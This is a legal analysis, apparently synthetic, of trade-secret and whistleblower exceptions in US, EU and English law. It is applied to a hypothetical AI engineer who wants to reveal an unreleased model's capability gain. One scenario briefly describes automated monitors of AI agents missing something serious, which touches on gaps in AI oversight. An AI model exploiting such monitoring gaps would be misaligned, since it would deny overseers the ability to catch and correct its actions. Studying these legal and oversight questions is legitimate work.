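# Public-interest and whistleblower exceptions to trade secret protection, and whether they cover undisclosed AI capability gains

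## What trade secret law protects, and the example used throughout

Trade secret law protects valuable business information that a company keeps to itself. Source code, recipes, customer lists and research results can all qualify. The owner does not have to publish or register anything, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. However, the owner has no claim against a rival who works out the same thing independently. A patent, by contrast, gives its holder a monopoly on an invention for a fixed term in return for publishing it.

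Companies can also use secrecy to hide fraud or danger, so legislatures and courts in many countries have made exceptions for people who reveal wrongdoing, mostly with familiar wrongs in mind, such as pollution, tax fraud and unsafe products. AI developers are a less familiar case. A developer may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it, and such models now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Some employees will therefore know of a large *capability gain*, meaning an advance in what the developer's AI can do, including how far it speeds up the developer's own AI research. Whether they can tell anyone depends partly on the exceptions, which vary widely between laws, and partly on whether the information is a trade secret at all.

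### The three elements of a trade secret

The U.S. federal definition of a trade secret is in section 1839(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" that meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Lawyers usually divide this into three elements, as the treatise chapter *§ 5.01 Introduction* does: the information is not public, the owner protects it, and its value comes from secrecy.

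The European Union has nearly the same test. Article 2(1) of its Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, according to the *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* (2024) by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

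Both definitions depend on what a particular group of people knows, rather than what the general public knows. In the EU, that group is people in the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question. In the US, it is anyone who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. Congress substituted that wording for "the public" in 2016. If every rival laboratory already knows something, it is not a trade secret, even if the general public has never heard of it.

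### Misappropriation and its consequences

*Misappropriation* means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret unlawfully. An engineer who learned a secret honestly, in the course of ordinary work, can become liable just by talking about it. The U.S. Code prohibits disclosing a secret without the owner's consent after learning it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret. Article 4 of the European Union's directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or any other duty of secrecy.

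Both laws can also impose liability on a person who discloses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who had a duty not to reveal it. The text, read literally, covers a journalist who does this, unless an exception applies.

The owner's usual response is to sue. A US court can issue an injunction, an order to stop. The injunction may not forbid a person to take a new job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. The court can also award damages for the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust gain not counted in that loss, or it can order a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may increase the damages to as much as three times the original sum and order the loser to pay the owner's legal fees. The owner has three years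 to sue from the time it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. A leading AI developer's lead over its rivals may be worth billions of dollars, so its claimed loss could easily exceed what an individual could pay.

European law offers similar remedies but gives judges more explicit room to moderate them. WIPO lists injunctions, the recall or destruction of infringing goods, and damages appropriate to the harm where the infringer knew or ought to have known that the conduct was unlawful. When deciding on an injunction, a court must consider the public interest and fundamental rights along with the value of the secret and the conduct of the person sued. An employee who falls just outside an exception might therefore still get a milder order. Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, provided they respect its safeguards, and they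 set their own limitation periods of up to six years.

The two systems differ most clearly in criminal law. The directive contains no criminal sanctions and leaves them to national law. Section 1832 of the U.S. Code punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison. Section 1831 punishes economic espionage, meaning theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government, with up to fifteen years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

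Neither crime would ordinarily fit an employee who wants to raise the alarm, though this is only probable. Section 1832 requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, as well as an intent to injure the owner or knowledge that the act will do so. A person who warns a regulator has no such economic aim, nor do most people who talk to a reporter. It would be different if the employee sold the information or passed it to a competitor. An employee who argued that the model had never gone on sale would have a weak defence. Since 2012 the section has covered secrets related to products or services "used in" commerce as well as those intended for it, and a model that helps to build commercial products is arguably both related to them and in use.

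### Confidentiality agreements

Almost every employee of an AI company will have signed a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement. The duty under this contract comes from the employee's promise, so the information does not have to meet the three elements of a trade secret. It only has to fit the contract's description, which may cover everything the employee learns at work that the company has not published, including facts with no commercial value.

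U.S. and EU law both distinguish trade secrets from other information that a contract may restrict. The U.S. Code requires employers to give notice of certain whistleblower rights in any contract governing "a trade secret or other confidential information", so Congress evidently assumed that contracts cover more than trade secrets. The directive's opening chapter, *Subject matter and scope*, provides that the directive gives no grounds for limiting employees' use of information that is not a trade secret, or for adding restrictions to their contracts beyond those that other EU or national law allows. That other law determines whether contractual limits are valid.

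A company can therefore bring a trade secret claim, a contract claim, or both. If the trade secret claim fails because one of the elements is missing, the contract claim can still proceed. An exception to trade secret law also does not automatically excuse a breach of contract. The US immunity, for instance, refers only to liability under trade secret law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of silence on public policy grounds, but those grounds differ from place to place and are hard for an employee to predict. Contract remedies are generally milder than those for misappropriation and do not include tripled damages or prison. Some companies have made up for this by adding penalties of their own. The best-known example is OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk.

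### Immunity, defence and protection from retaliation

People often say that a law "protects whistleblowers" without specifying what it protects them from. There are at least three possibilities, and they leave the whistleblower in quite different positions.

An *immunity* is a rule that a person is not liable for a given disclosure. The main US example covers certain confidential reports to government officials and attorneys. A *defence* is a reason for avoiding liability that the person sued must raise and usually prove. Under Article 5 of the European Union's directive, for example, member states must ensure that a court dismisses the owner's application if the disclosure falls into one of several listed cases, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The two differ less than they seem to, since someone who claims an immunity may still have to show that the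 disclosure met its conditions. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to speak, because the conditions of an immunity tend to be ones they can check beforehand, such as who will receive the information and whether it will be in confidence, whereas a defence often depends on a judge's later view of motive or public interest.

*Anti-retaliation protection* bars a company from punishing a worker for making a report. It typically lets a fired worker sue for reinstatement or lost pay. It does not by itself remove liability for disclosing a secret, so the same worker could in principle win the employment case and lose the trade secret case. The U.S. Code addresses part of this problem by letting a worker who sues over retaliation show the trade secret to an attorney and use it in court, if the worker files every document containing it under seal. Without such a rule, the lawsuit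 might count as another disclosure.

### Is a capability gain a trade secret?

The method behind a capability gain clearly qualifies as a trade secret. A training technique that makes a model much better at research is technical information, rivals would pay a lot for it, and the developer guards it. It is harder to say whether the fact that the gain has happened, with no explanation of how, also qualifies.

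Two developers have chosen to publish facts of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its central figure, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, was that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy), and it means that the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the third level, "collaborates", or above, and none of the areas measured was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for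 July, had Claude investigate how staff carried out each kind of task, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. The figure therefore depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own models and on records that no outsider can see.

OpenAI followed in November with *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted.

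Suppose that a developer had figures like these and kept them to itself. Would they meet the three elements?

Reasonable measures are the least of the difficulties. Developers restrict access, make staff sign confidentiality agreements and hide projects behind codenames. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, even the codenames it received were different from the ones in use inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

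Whether information is secret depends on how specific it is. It is common knowledge in the industry that leading developers have internal models stronger than their public ones, so nobody could own that fact as a secret. How much a particular model has sped up a particular company can be secret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* draws a similar conclusion from METR's data. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that argument no longer held once internal models were included. A rival cannot readily ascertain something that shows up only in unreleased models.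 That secrecy ends when the developer releases the model, because competitors can then test it and infer much of the rest.

The main dispute would be over whether the information has economic value. The argument for protection is that a rival that learns a competitor's research has doubled in speed knows that some approach works, and can move money and computing power towards finding it. Investors could also profit from the news, and the US definition may be wide enough to count them because it refers to anyone who can obtain economic value. The definition also accepts potential value, which sets a low bar. A trade secret does not have to be a method. The Benelux intellectual property office, BOIP (2017), includes pricing information, market analyses, personnel information and business planning among the trade secrets that small companies prize most, and much of that is fact rather than method.

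On the other hand, rivals already believe that AI speeds up AI research and are pursuing it as hard as they can, so they may learn little they would act on from a number alone. Information can also be awkward to disclose without being valuable because competitors lack it. For example, a developer might stay silent to avoid regulation or public alarm. Either could do the company real harm, but avoiding that harm is not obviously the kind of value the definitions require, and a court might reasonably ask the company to show what a competitor would gain.

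Anthropic's dealings with METR give some idea of which information a developer itself wants to keep secret. After an eleven-week investigation, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but it allowed METR to publish these conclusions and the months in which three unreleased models finished training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic did remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is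 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could give others a roadmap.

So Anthropic treated the size of the gain as publishable and its causes as secret. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the size of a gain is worth much less to rivals than the method behind it. An owner can give away one valuable secret and keep another, and a different company might value keeping the figure secret more. A specific and current figure for an unreleased model probably can be a trade secret, at least in the US, while a general statement that "our internal models are much better" probably can't. The claim to protection is weaker for the figure than for the method, and a court that doubted the company's motives could reject it.

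Fact and method are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. METR remarked that some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they concealed. A company can easily deny an employee's bare claim that research has doubled in speed. To be believed, the employee may need evidence of the kind that an earlier METR paper, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists as non-public: internal research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models. That evidence is much more likely to qualify as a trade secret than the claim itself.

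### The example engineer

This report applies each exception to the same example to make them easier to compare. An engineer works for a large AI developer in whichever country or state has the law being discussed, and has signed a confidentiality agreement. A few months ago, the company finished training a model that it has not released. Its researchers use the model every day and now work about twice as fast as before. The engineer learned this in the normal course of the job, without unauthorized access. The engineer wants to reveal the gain and its size, with enough evidence to be believed, but not the model's weights, its code or how the company trained it.

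The example also assumes that the gain is a trade secret. If it were not, the engineer could be liable only under the contract, and the exceptions to trade secret law would be irrelevant.

The versions of the example differ in what the company has done. In version 1, it has said nothing, and no law required it to speak. This is plausible. OpenAI argues that laboratories should be required to track and publicly report indicators of this kind, which suggests that much current reporting is voluntary. In version 2, the company has broken the law, either by making a false statement about its models or by failing to make a required report.

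In version 3 the company has broken no law, but the engineer reasonably believes that its internal use of the model is dangerous. Such a belief might rest on facts like those Anthropic has published about its own operations. According to Raj, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Anthropic presents this as a working system of oversight. An engineer at a company with a weaker system, or one who had watched the monitors miss something serious, could reasonably be alarmed without being able to name a rule the company had broken.

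In each version the engineer may go to a regulator, in confidence, or to a journalist, for publication. That makes six combinations.

| | To a regulator, in confidence | To a journalist, for publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1:** silence, no law broken | A lawful gain that officials may have no power to act on | A lawful gain, on which the public has heard nothing |
| **Version 2:** false statement or missing report | A suspected violation, reported to the people who enforce the law | A suspected violation, made known to everyone |
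| **Version 3:** no law broken, reasonable belief in danger | A danger, but no violation to report | A danger made known to everyone, with no violation behind it |

The recipient matters as much as the version. A regulator can keep the information confidential, so the company may lose nothing to its competitors. Publication reveals the information to competitors and permanently ends its secrecy. But a regulator with no authority over lawful research may be unable to act on what it learns, and in versions 1 and 3 public attention might be the only thing that could change the company's conduct.

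## The English iniquity defence

An engineer who revealed a capability gain in England would most likely face a claim for *breach of confidence*, which a company can bring against someone who misuses information received in confidence. Judges developed both the claim and the exception to it case by case. The exception started as a narrow rule about *iniquity*, meaning wrongdoing that the courts will not help to keep secret, and has grown into a broader public interest defence. Lawyers still use both names, sometimes interchangeably.

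Courts usually take the elements of the claim from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers)*, a 1968 dispute over a moped engine. Megarry J held that the information must be confidential, that the defendant must have received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the defendant must have used it without permission to the claimant's detriment. The detriment requirement is the least settled. Koomen, in *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence*, notes a 1988 decision in which Rose J granted an injunction without requiring proof that using the information would cause harm.

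The company could probably prove all of this against the example engineer, because the size of the gain is not public, the engineer learned it at work under a confidentiality agreement, and telling an outsider is an unauthorised use. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the exception applies.

### From fraud to "just cause or excuse"

In *Gartside v Outram*, decided in 1856 and reported the next year, a firm sued its former sales clerk to stop him revealing how it did business. The clerk alleged in his defence that the business was fraudulent. Wood V-C held that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". An employer could not tell an employee about a crime or fraud and then demand silence, because a court that enforced the silence would be enforcing an agreement to hide wrongdoing. On this reasoning no duty of confidence arises, so strictly the rule is not an exception.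 As Koomen observes, it would seem to follow that the clerk could tell anyone, even for money, but later judges did not accept that.

The Court of Appeal extended the rule in *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967). A laundry company's sales manager resigned, took company documents and gave them to a newspaper. He said the company had failed to register agreements as the Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1956 required, and had sent customers a misleading circular about its prices. The company asked the court to strike out this defence before trial, and the court refused. Lord Denning said the rule was not confined to crime and fraud but covered any misconduct serious enough that the public ought to know of it. Salmon LJ added that what counted as iniquity in 1856 might be too narrow, or too wide, for 1967. The circular had apparently broken no law, yet Lord Denning thought it at least arguable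 that the public should hear the truth. Because the court decided only that the defence could go to trial, the case is weaker authority than its later fame suggests.

Two years later, in *Fraser v Evans*, Lord Denning described iniquity as merely one example of a "just cause or excuse" for breaking a confidence. An employee relying on just cause now admitted the duty and had to justify breaking it, whereas under *Gartside* the clerk had never owed one. Koomen complains that the new phrase is almost impossible to define and leaves each judge to decide what the public ought to know.

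Some judges tried to narrow the defence. In *Distillers v Times Newspapers*, a case about documents on the drug thalidomide, Talbot J held that negligence was not in the same class as crime or fraud, even if the newspaper could prove it. In *British Steel v Granada* (1980), an employee had leaked some 250 documents to a television company during a national strike. They showed that poor management was largely to blame for British Steel's losses, and that the government had intervened more than people believed. The main question was whether Granada had to name its source, but most of the law lords also thought it had been wrong to use the documents, because mismanagement was not misconduct. If these two decisions were the whole of the law, an AI developer that was careless with a powerful model, or kept quiet about it, could enforce its employees' silence.

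### *Lion Laboratories* and disclosure without wrongdoing

Other judges had already seen a difficulty with requiring misconduct. In *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), a case about telephone tapping, Megarry V-C imagined an employee who learns of an impending chemical disaster that is nobody's fault and unknown to the authorities. He thought the public interest might require the employee to tell them. The remark was an aside, but the example engineer in version 3 is in quite a similar position to that employee.

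The Court of Appeal decided the point in *Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others* (1984). Lion Laboratories made the Lion Intoximeter, which the police used to breath-test drivers. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press, indicating faults in the device that might have led to the wrongful conviction of a significant number of motorists. The company obtained an injunction against the two employees and Express Newspapers for breach of confidence and copyright. The defendants accepted that the documents were confidential and did not allege serious misconduct by the company, but the court still lifted the injunction.

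In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, Stephenson LJ used an example to explain why the defence did not require wrongdoing. Suppose the company had told the police that the device was unreliable, and the police had kept using it. The company would have done nothing wrong, but motorists would be in just as much danger of wrongful conviction, and the public would have just as much interest in finding out. It would therefore be strange if the employees lost their defence because the police were at fault. Griffiths LJ said that judges had come to speak of iniquity because most cases that justified a breach of confidence happened to involve disgraceful behaviour. He saw no sensible reason to make such behaviour a requirement, since it might be "vital in the public interest" to publish part of a blameless company's information.

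The word "vital" shows that the court required more than an interesting secret. Stephenson LJ described a serious question affecting the lives and even the liberty of an unknown number of people. He warned that the media have their own commercial reasons to publish, and that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body rather than the press. He said the informer's motive did not matter. In an interim decision, the court allowed the newspaper to publish pending trial, without finding that anyone had been wrongly convicted or that the defence would finally succeed.

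Koomen doubts that the employees needed to go to the press, since they could have gone to the police first and then to the Home Office. If both had ignored the warning, that failure might itself have counted as a misdeed. But the Home Office had approved the device and the police relied on it every day, so both would have been reviewing their own decisions.

### *Spycatcher* and the balance of public interests

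Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher* that alleged crimes and treason inside the service. The government tried to stop three British newspapers from printing the book's contents. By October 1988, when the House of Lords decided *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), the book was on sale all over the world, and the law lords refused a permanent injunction because nothing was left to protect. They also held that a competing public interest could outweigh a duty of confidence. Lord Goff gave what has become the standard explanation, that the law protects confidences because doing so serves the public interest, so a stronger public interest in disclosure can override that protection.

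*The Sunday Times*, which had printed its first extract two days before the American publication, still lost its case and had to account for its profits. It could not rely on the iniquity defence, because some allegations of crime in a book do not justify publishing the rest of it.

The law lords declined to say much about how the balance works. Lord Griffiths thought that judges were used to such exercises and that it would be unwise to write rules for situations nobody could yet foresee. That approach makes outcomes hard to predict, as Koomen illustrates with the Australian litigation over the same book, in which Kirby P found the public interest in disclosure close to overwhelming. He was weighing the interests of a different public, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but that is little help to an employee who wants to know the answer before speaking.

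### The right recipient

Most of the employees and professionals who succeeded with the defence after *Lion Laboratories* had gone to an official body, or wanted to. *Francome v Mirror Group*, decided the same year, shows why. A newspaper had obtained illegal recordings of a jockey's telephone calls, which it said revealed breaches of the rules of racing. Sir John Donaldson MR accepted that there might be a public interest in giving the recordings to the police or the racing authorities, but saw none in printing them. He said the media are especially prone to mistake their own interest for the public's.

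Scott J applied similar thinking to an ordinary business in *Re a Company's Application* (1989). A former senior employee of a financial adviser wanted to report the firm to its regulator, FIMBRA, for breaking the rules, and to the Inland Revenue over its taxes. The firm asked for an injunction covering both reports. Scott J exempted both reports from the injunction because the duty of confidence did not extend to "matters that it is the province of those authorities to investigate". He reasoned that the firm would suffer little harm if the regulator found the allegations groundless or chose not to pursue them. If the regulator investigated and found something wrong, the firm would suffer only what it might have suffered anyway, since the regulator could carry out spot checks. But he said the employee would have had no defence if the threat had been to tell the general public.

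The word "province" limits this reasoning. Scott J would have let the employee tell the Inland Revenue only about tax. Koomen points out that tax matters can be hard to separate from the rest of the business when the tax figures make no sense without it. A capability gain raises a bigger version of this problem because it may not fall within any regulator's province.

*W v Edgell* (1990) shows how courts treat disclosures about danger rather than wrongdoing. A patient held in a secure hospital after killing five people had applied for release, and his lawyers commissioned a psychiatrist's report. They withdrew the application when the report was unfavourable. The psychiatrist feared that officials would make decisions about the patient without knowing of his interest in explosives, so he sent the report to the hospital and the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to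 do so. Bingham LJ emphasised that the psychiatrist had exercised sound professional judgement, that there was a real risk of danger to the public, and that the disclosure was to the responsible authorities. He would have found a breach of confidence without hesitation if the psychiatrist had gone to a newspaper.

### The modern test

The Human Rights Act, in force since 2000, requires courts to protect freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge who restricts it must now find that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Act also makes it harder to stop a publication before trial. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords held that a company seeking an injunction must usually show that it will probably win at trial. A former accountant of a nightclub group had taken copies of its documents to a Liverpool newspaper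 and alleged corruption. The law lords lifted the injunction.

Proportionality also lets a court allow disclosure of some parts of a secret and not others. In *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* (2001), the Mayor wanted to publish a critical report on the plan to bring private companies into the Underground. The Court of Appeal allowed publication of a version without the commercially sensitive figures. An engineer who reveals the size of a capability gain but not the method could make a similar argument.

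The leading statement of the test, in *Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), is less encouraging. *The Mail on Sunday* had printed extracts from a private journal, leaked by someone in the Prince's office, in which he recorded his impressions of the handover of Hong Kong. The newspaper argued that the political opinions of the heir to the throne were a matter of public interest. The Court of Appeal ruled for the Prince, holding that this was not enough. A court must ask whether, in all the circumstances, it is in the public interest to break the duty of confidence, and upholding such duties is itself a public interest that weighs heavily, particularly in employment.

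Twelve years later, in *ABC v Telegraph Media Group*, the Court of Appeal applied the same test to settlement agreements between a businessman's companies and employees who had accused him of harassment. It temporarily barred the newspaper from publishing, and gave weight to the independent legal advice the employees had when they signed. The agreements had also left them free to report crimes and to make disclosures protected by the whistleblowing legislation. A company can thus improve its position against the press by allowing employees to report to the authorities.

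AI capabilities are a matter of public interest, but under the *Prince of Wales* test the engineer also has to show why this particular fact justifies breaking the confidentiality promise they made, and why a confidential report would not have been enough.

### Employees who take documents

The example engineer may need to take documents to be believed, but courts in recent judgments have treated this much more harshly than speaking.

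Jerry Kofi Logo worked for Payone, a German payments company, until 2021. He sent about 150 emails from his work account to private accounts and secretly recorded colleagues, then passed material to regulators in Germany and Britain and started an online magazine about his dispute with the company. In May 2023 a judge ordered him to stop using Payone's confidential information and to hand it back, but exempted disclosures to a list of regulators. In *Payone GmbH v Jerry Kofi Logo* (2023), Lane J in the High Court struck out Logo's public interest defence. The exemption already covered any public interest in telling the regulators, and they could get any further documents they wanted from Payone.

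Saini J made the injunction permanent in 2024. He said the courts will not approve of employees helping themselves to documents, even for anticipated "regulatory issues or protected disclosures". Employers are likely to quote this remark often. Littleton Chambers, a set of barristers that acts for both employers and employees, highlighted it and considers that it goes further than earlier decisions. Its significance is easy to overstate, however, because Logo's defence was no longer before the court and the judge was only saying what he would have thought of it. Logo had also taken material wholesale. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of Payone's barrister, the judgment also shows that information can stay confidential even after an employee has used it in open tribunal proceedings.

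Marian Okunola had even less success in the High Court's *Titan Wealth Holdings Limited & Ors v Marian Okunola (Trial)* (2024). An investment group had dismissed her as a risk manager after eleven days, and she later sent mass emails containing client lists and regulatory correspondence. She argued that the clients were entitled to know how the company handled their assets. Hill J rejected this on the facts because Okunola had waited more than a year, the information was out of date, and she knew that the regulator was already involved. Hill J also held that her motive could not in law be a defence. This is consistent with *Lion Laboratories*, where a bad motive could not defeat the defence, because the defence depends on the information and who needs it. Okunola received a suspended prison sentence for breaking an earlier injunction and had to pay £50,000 in damages for misusing the information.

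Hill J calculated that sum by asking, in effect, what a competitor would have paid to use the information. That should worry anyone at an AI company, because a rival might pay far more for internal research results than for a list of investment clients, though it would pay much less for the figure alone than for the method.

Other decisions leave more room for the defence. In the High Court's *Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited v Jayne Katherine Burrell & Anor* (2025), an anonymous source had posted internal emails to the husband of a dismissed company lawyer. The husband thought they showed that her redundancy was a sham. The company relied on the earlier judgments about employees who take documents, but the judge distinguished them because the couple had not taken anything. He accepted that there might be a defence if the emails revealed a deliberate attempt to conduct a sham redundancy.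 He also rejected the argument that the lawyer had to surrender every copy to the solicitors she suspected of advising on the sham. The company's bill for the first two weeks of litigation exceeded £260,000, and the judge recognised that such costs could intimidate an employee into dropping a good claim.

According to PLC Magazine (2021), the High Court held in *Brake v Guy* that the defence may be available however the defendant obtained the information, so obtaining it wrongfully does not automatically defeat the defence. Demanding money, however, can undermine it. In *Espire Infolabs v Sharma* (2026), reported in Solicitors Journal, a former IT project manager threatened to expose the personal data of private club members unless he received a six-figure sum. The court gave judgment against him without a full trial and ordered him to repay his termination payment.

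An employee is usually safest speaking in general terms. vLex's *Linklaters LLP v Frank Mellish* reports that the law firm sought an injunction to stop a former employee from disclosing complainants' identities and details of internal discussions, but did not try to stop him speaking generally. For the example engineer, this would mean describing the gain and saying which records would confirm it, without taking the records. Lane J could assume that a financial regulator would be able to obtain documents from the company, but no British authority has an equivalent power to demand a developer's records simply because its AI has improved. Officials may therefore be unable to obtain the evidence that the engineer leaves behind.

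### The Trade Secrets Regulations 2018

English law had no separate trade secrets legislation until the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU directive without replacing the case law. Under regulation 3, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful where it amounts to a breach of confidence. A whistleblower who defeats the claim for breach of confidence should therefore also defeat the claim under the Regulations. The Regulations do not reproduce the directive's list of exceptions, and the public interest defence takes its place.

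Companies commonly claim both breach of confidence and misuse of trade secrets, as in *Illiquidx v Altana Wealth Ors*, which reached the Court of Appeal after a judge had found for the claimant on both. The Regulations mainly affect procedure and remedies. They carry over the directive's list of factors for injunctions, including the public interest, and set a limitation period of six years in England.

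The court can also restrict access to the hearing. In *Darchem Engineering Limited v Andrew Richardson* (2025), a company suing a former employee asked for a private hearing under regulation 10 but accepted that the judgment could be public. An AI developer would have good reason to ask for the same. If the court agreed, the public might learn little about the capability gain from the trial.

English criminal law is comparatively lenient about trade secrets. It has no general offence of stealing them, and the National Security Act 2023 criminalises disclosing them only where there is a connection with a foreign power.

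### The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998

The Public Interest Disclosure Act, which added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996, mainly protects workers from retaliation. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was a *protected disclosure*. The worker needs no minimum period of service to claim, and compensation is uncapped.

To qualify, a disclosure must convey information that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest. The worker must also reasonably believe that it tends to show something on a statutory list:

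- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- the deliberate concealment of any of these.

A disclosure can concern past, present or likely future events. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list from April 2026 and provides for voiding agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. Neither change helps a worker who discloses an AI capability gain.

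The Act lists danger to health or safety separately from breach of a legal obligation, so Parliament, like the court in *Lion Laboratories*, did not require wrongdoing. But concealment counts only if the thing concealed is itself on the list, so the Act does not cover a company's concealment of a capability gain that is lawful and safe.

The conditions for protection become stricter as the audience grows. They are least strict for disclosures to the employer or a legal adviser. Next come *prescribed persons*, who are mostly regulators. A government order lists them and the subjects each one covers. A worker who discloses to one must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its subjects and that the allegation is substantially true. As of 2025, the list did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

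A worker who discloses to anyone else, including a journalist, must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of three further conditions must hold: the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person, the worker reasonably fears retaliation for doing so, or no prescribed person exists and the worker reasonably fears that the employer will destroy or conceal the evidence. A separate route for "exceptionally serious" failures drops these three conditions but keeps the requirements of truth, reasonableness and no personal gain.

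Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void in so far as it purports to prevent a protected disclosure. This covers both employment contracts and settlements, so the engineer's confidentiality agreement could not stop a disclosure that met the Act's conditions. But the section refers only to agreements, and the Act does not expressly remove the duty of confidence that exists independently of any contract. A judge would probably be reluctant to find that a disclosure Parliament had protected was against the public interest. This is an inference from the balancing test, though, and Saini J's remark in *Payone* suggests that it may not extend to documents the worker took in order to make the disclosure.

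### The example engineer in England

These are my best estimates of how the six combinations would come out, assuming that the engineer describes the gain without taking documents.

| | Defence to breach of confidence | Protection under the 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | Doubtful | Probably none |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | Very unlikely | Probably none |
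| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Strong | Yes, if the regulator covers the subject |
| **Version 2**, to a journalist | Arguable | Possible, on the stricter conditions |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | Probable | Depends on the danger and the recipient |
| **Version 3**, to a journalist | Possible but difficult | Possible if the danger is exceptionally serious |

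Version 2 fits the defence most easily. Deceiving investors about the company's models may be an offence, and a confidential report to the Financial Conduct Authority would satisfy both *Re a Company's Application* and the 1998 Act. A failure to report capability gains is a less likely basis for the defence, because Britain has no statute that requires developers to report them as such.

Going to a journalist is riskier, but the defence could still succeed if the false statement was public. *Initial Services* supports disclosure to correct a misleading statement made to customers. In the proceedings behind the Court of Appeal's *Harrods Ltd. v Times Newspaper Ltd. & Ors* (2006), a newspaper had defended its articles about the store's treatment of executives partly on the ground that they corrected a false public image. Warren J treated this as an extension of the iniquity principle, but only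 in a pre-trial ruling on which documents the store had to disclose. Under the *Prince of Wales* test, the engineer would still need to explain why telling the regulator was not enough. The engineer could start by pointing out that a correction has to reach the people who believed the false statement.

In version 1 the engineer's defence is very weak, because there is no misconduct to expose, no danger to avert and nothing on the statutory list. It might succeed for a confidential report to officials, because such a report does so little harm to the company. That was part of Scott J's reasoning, but the officials in his case had the power to investigate the matters reported. The defence would almost certainly fail for a report to a newspaper. The argument that the public would like to know, and arguably should know, how fast AI is advancing is the kind that lost in *Prince of Wales*.

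The outcome in version 3 depends on how strong the evidence of danger is. *Malone* and *Egdell* both help an engineer who reports confidentially. One who has watched the monitoring system miss something serious, and who tells the AI Security Institute or a minister's department, is in much the same position as the psychiatrist who wrote to the Home Office. The institute is not a regulator, but that would matter little at common law if the judge saw it as a responsible authority. It matters more under the 1998 Act, where a disclosure to a body that is not on the list must meet the same stricter conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper.

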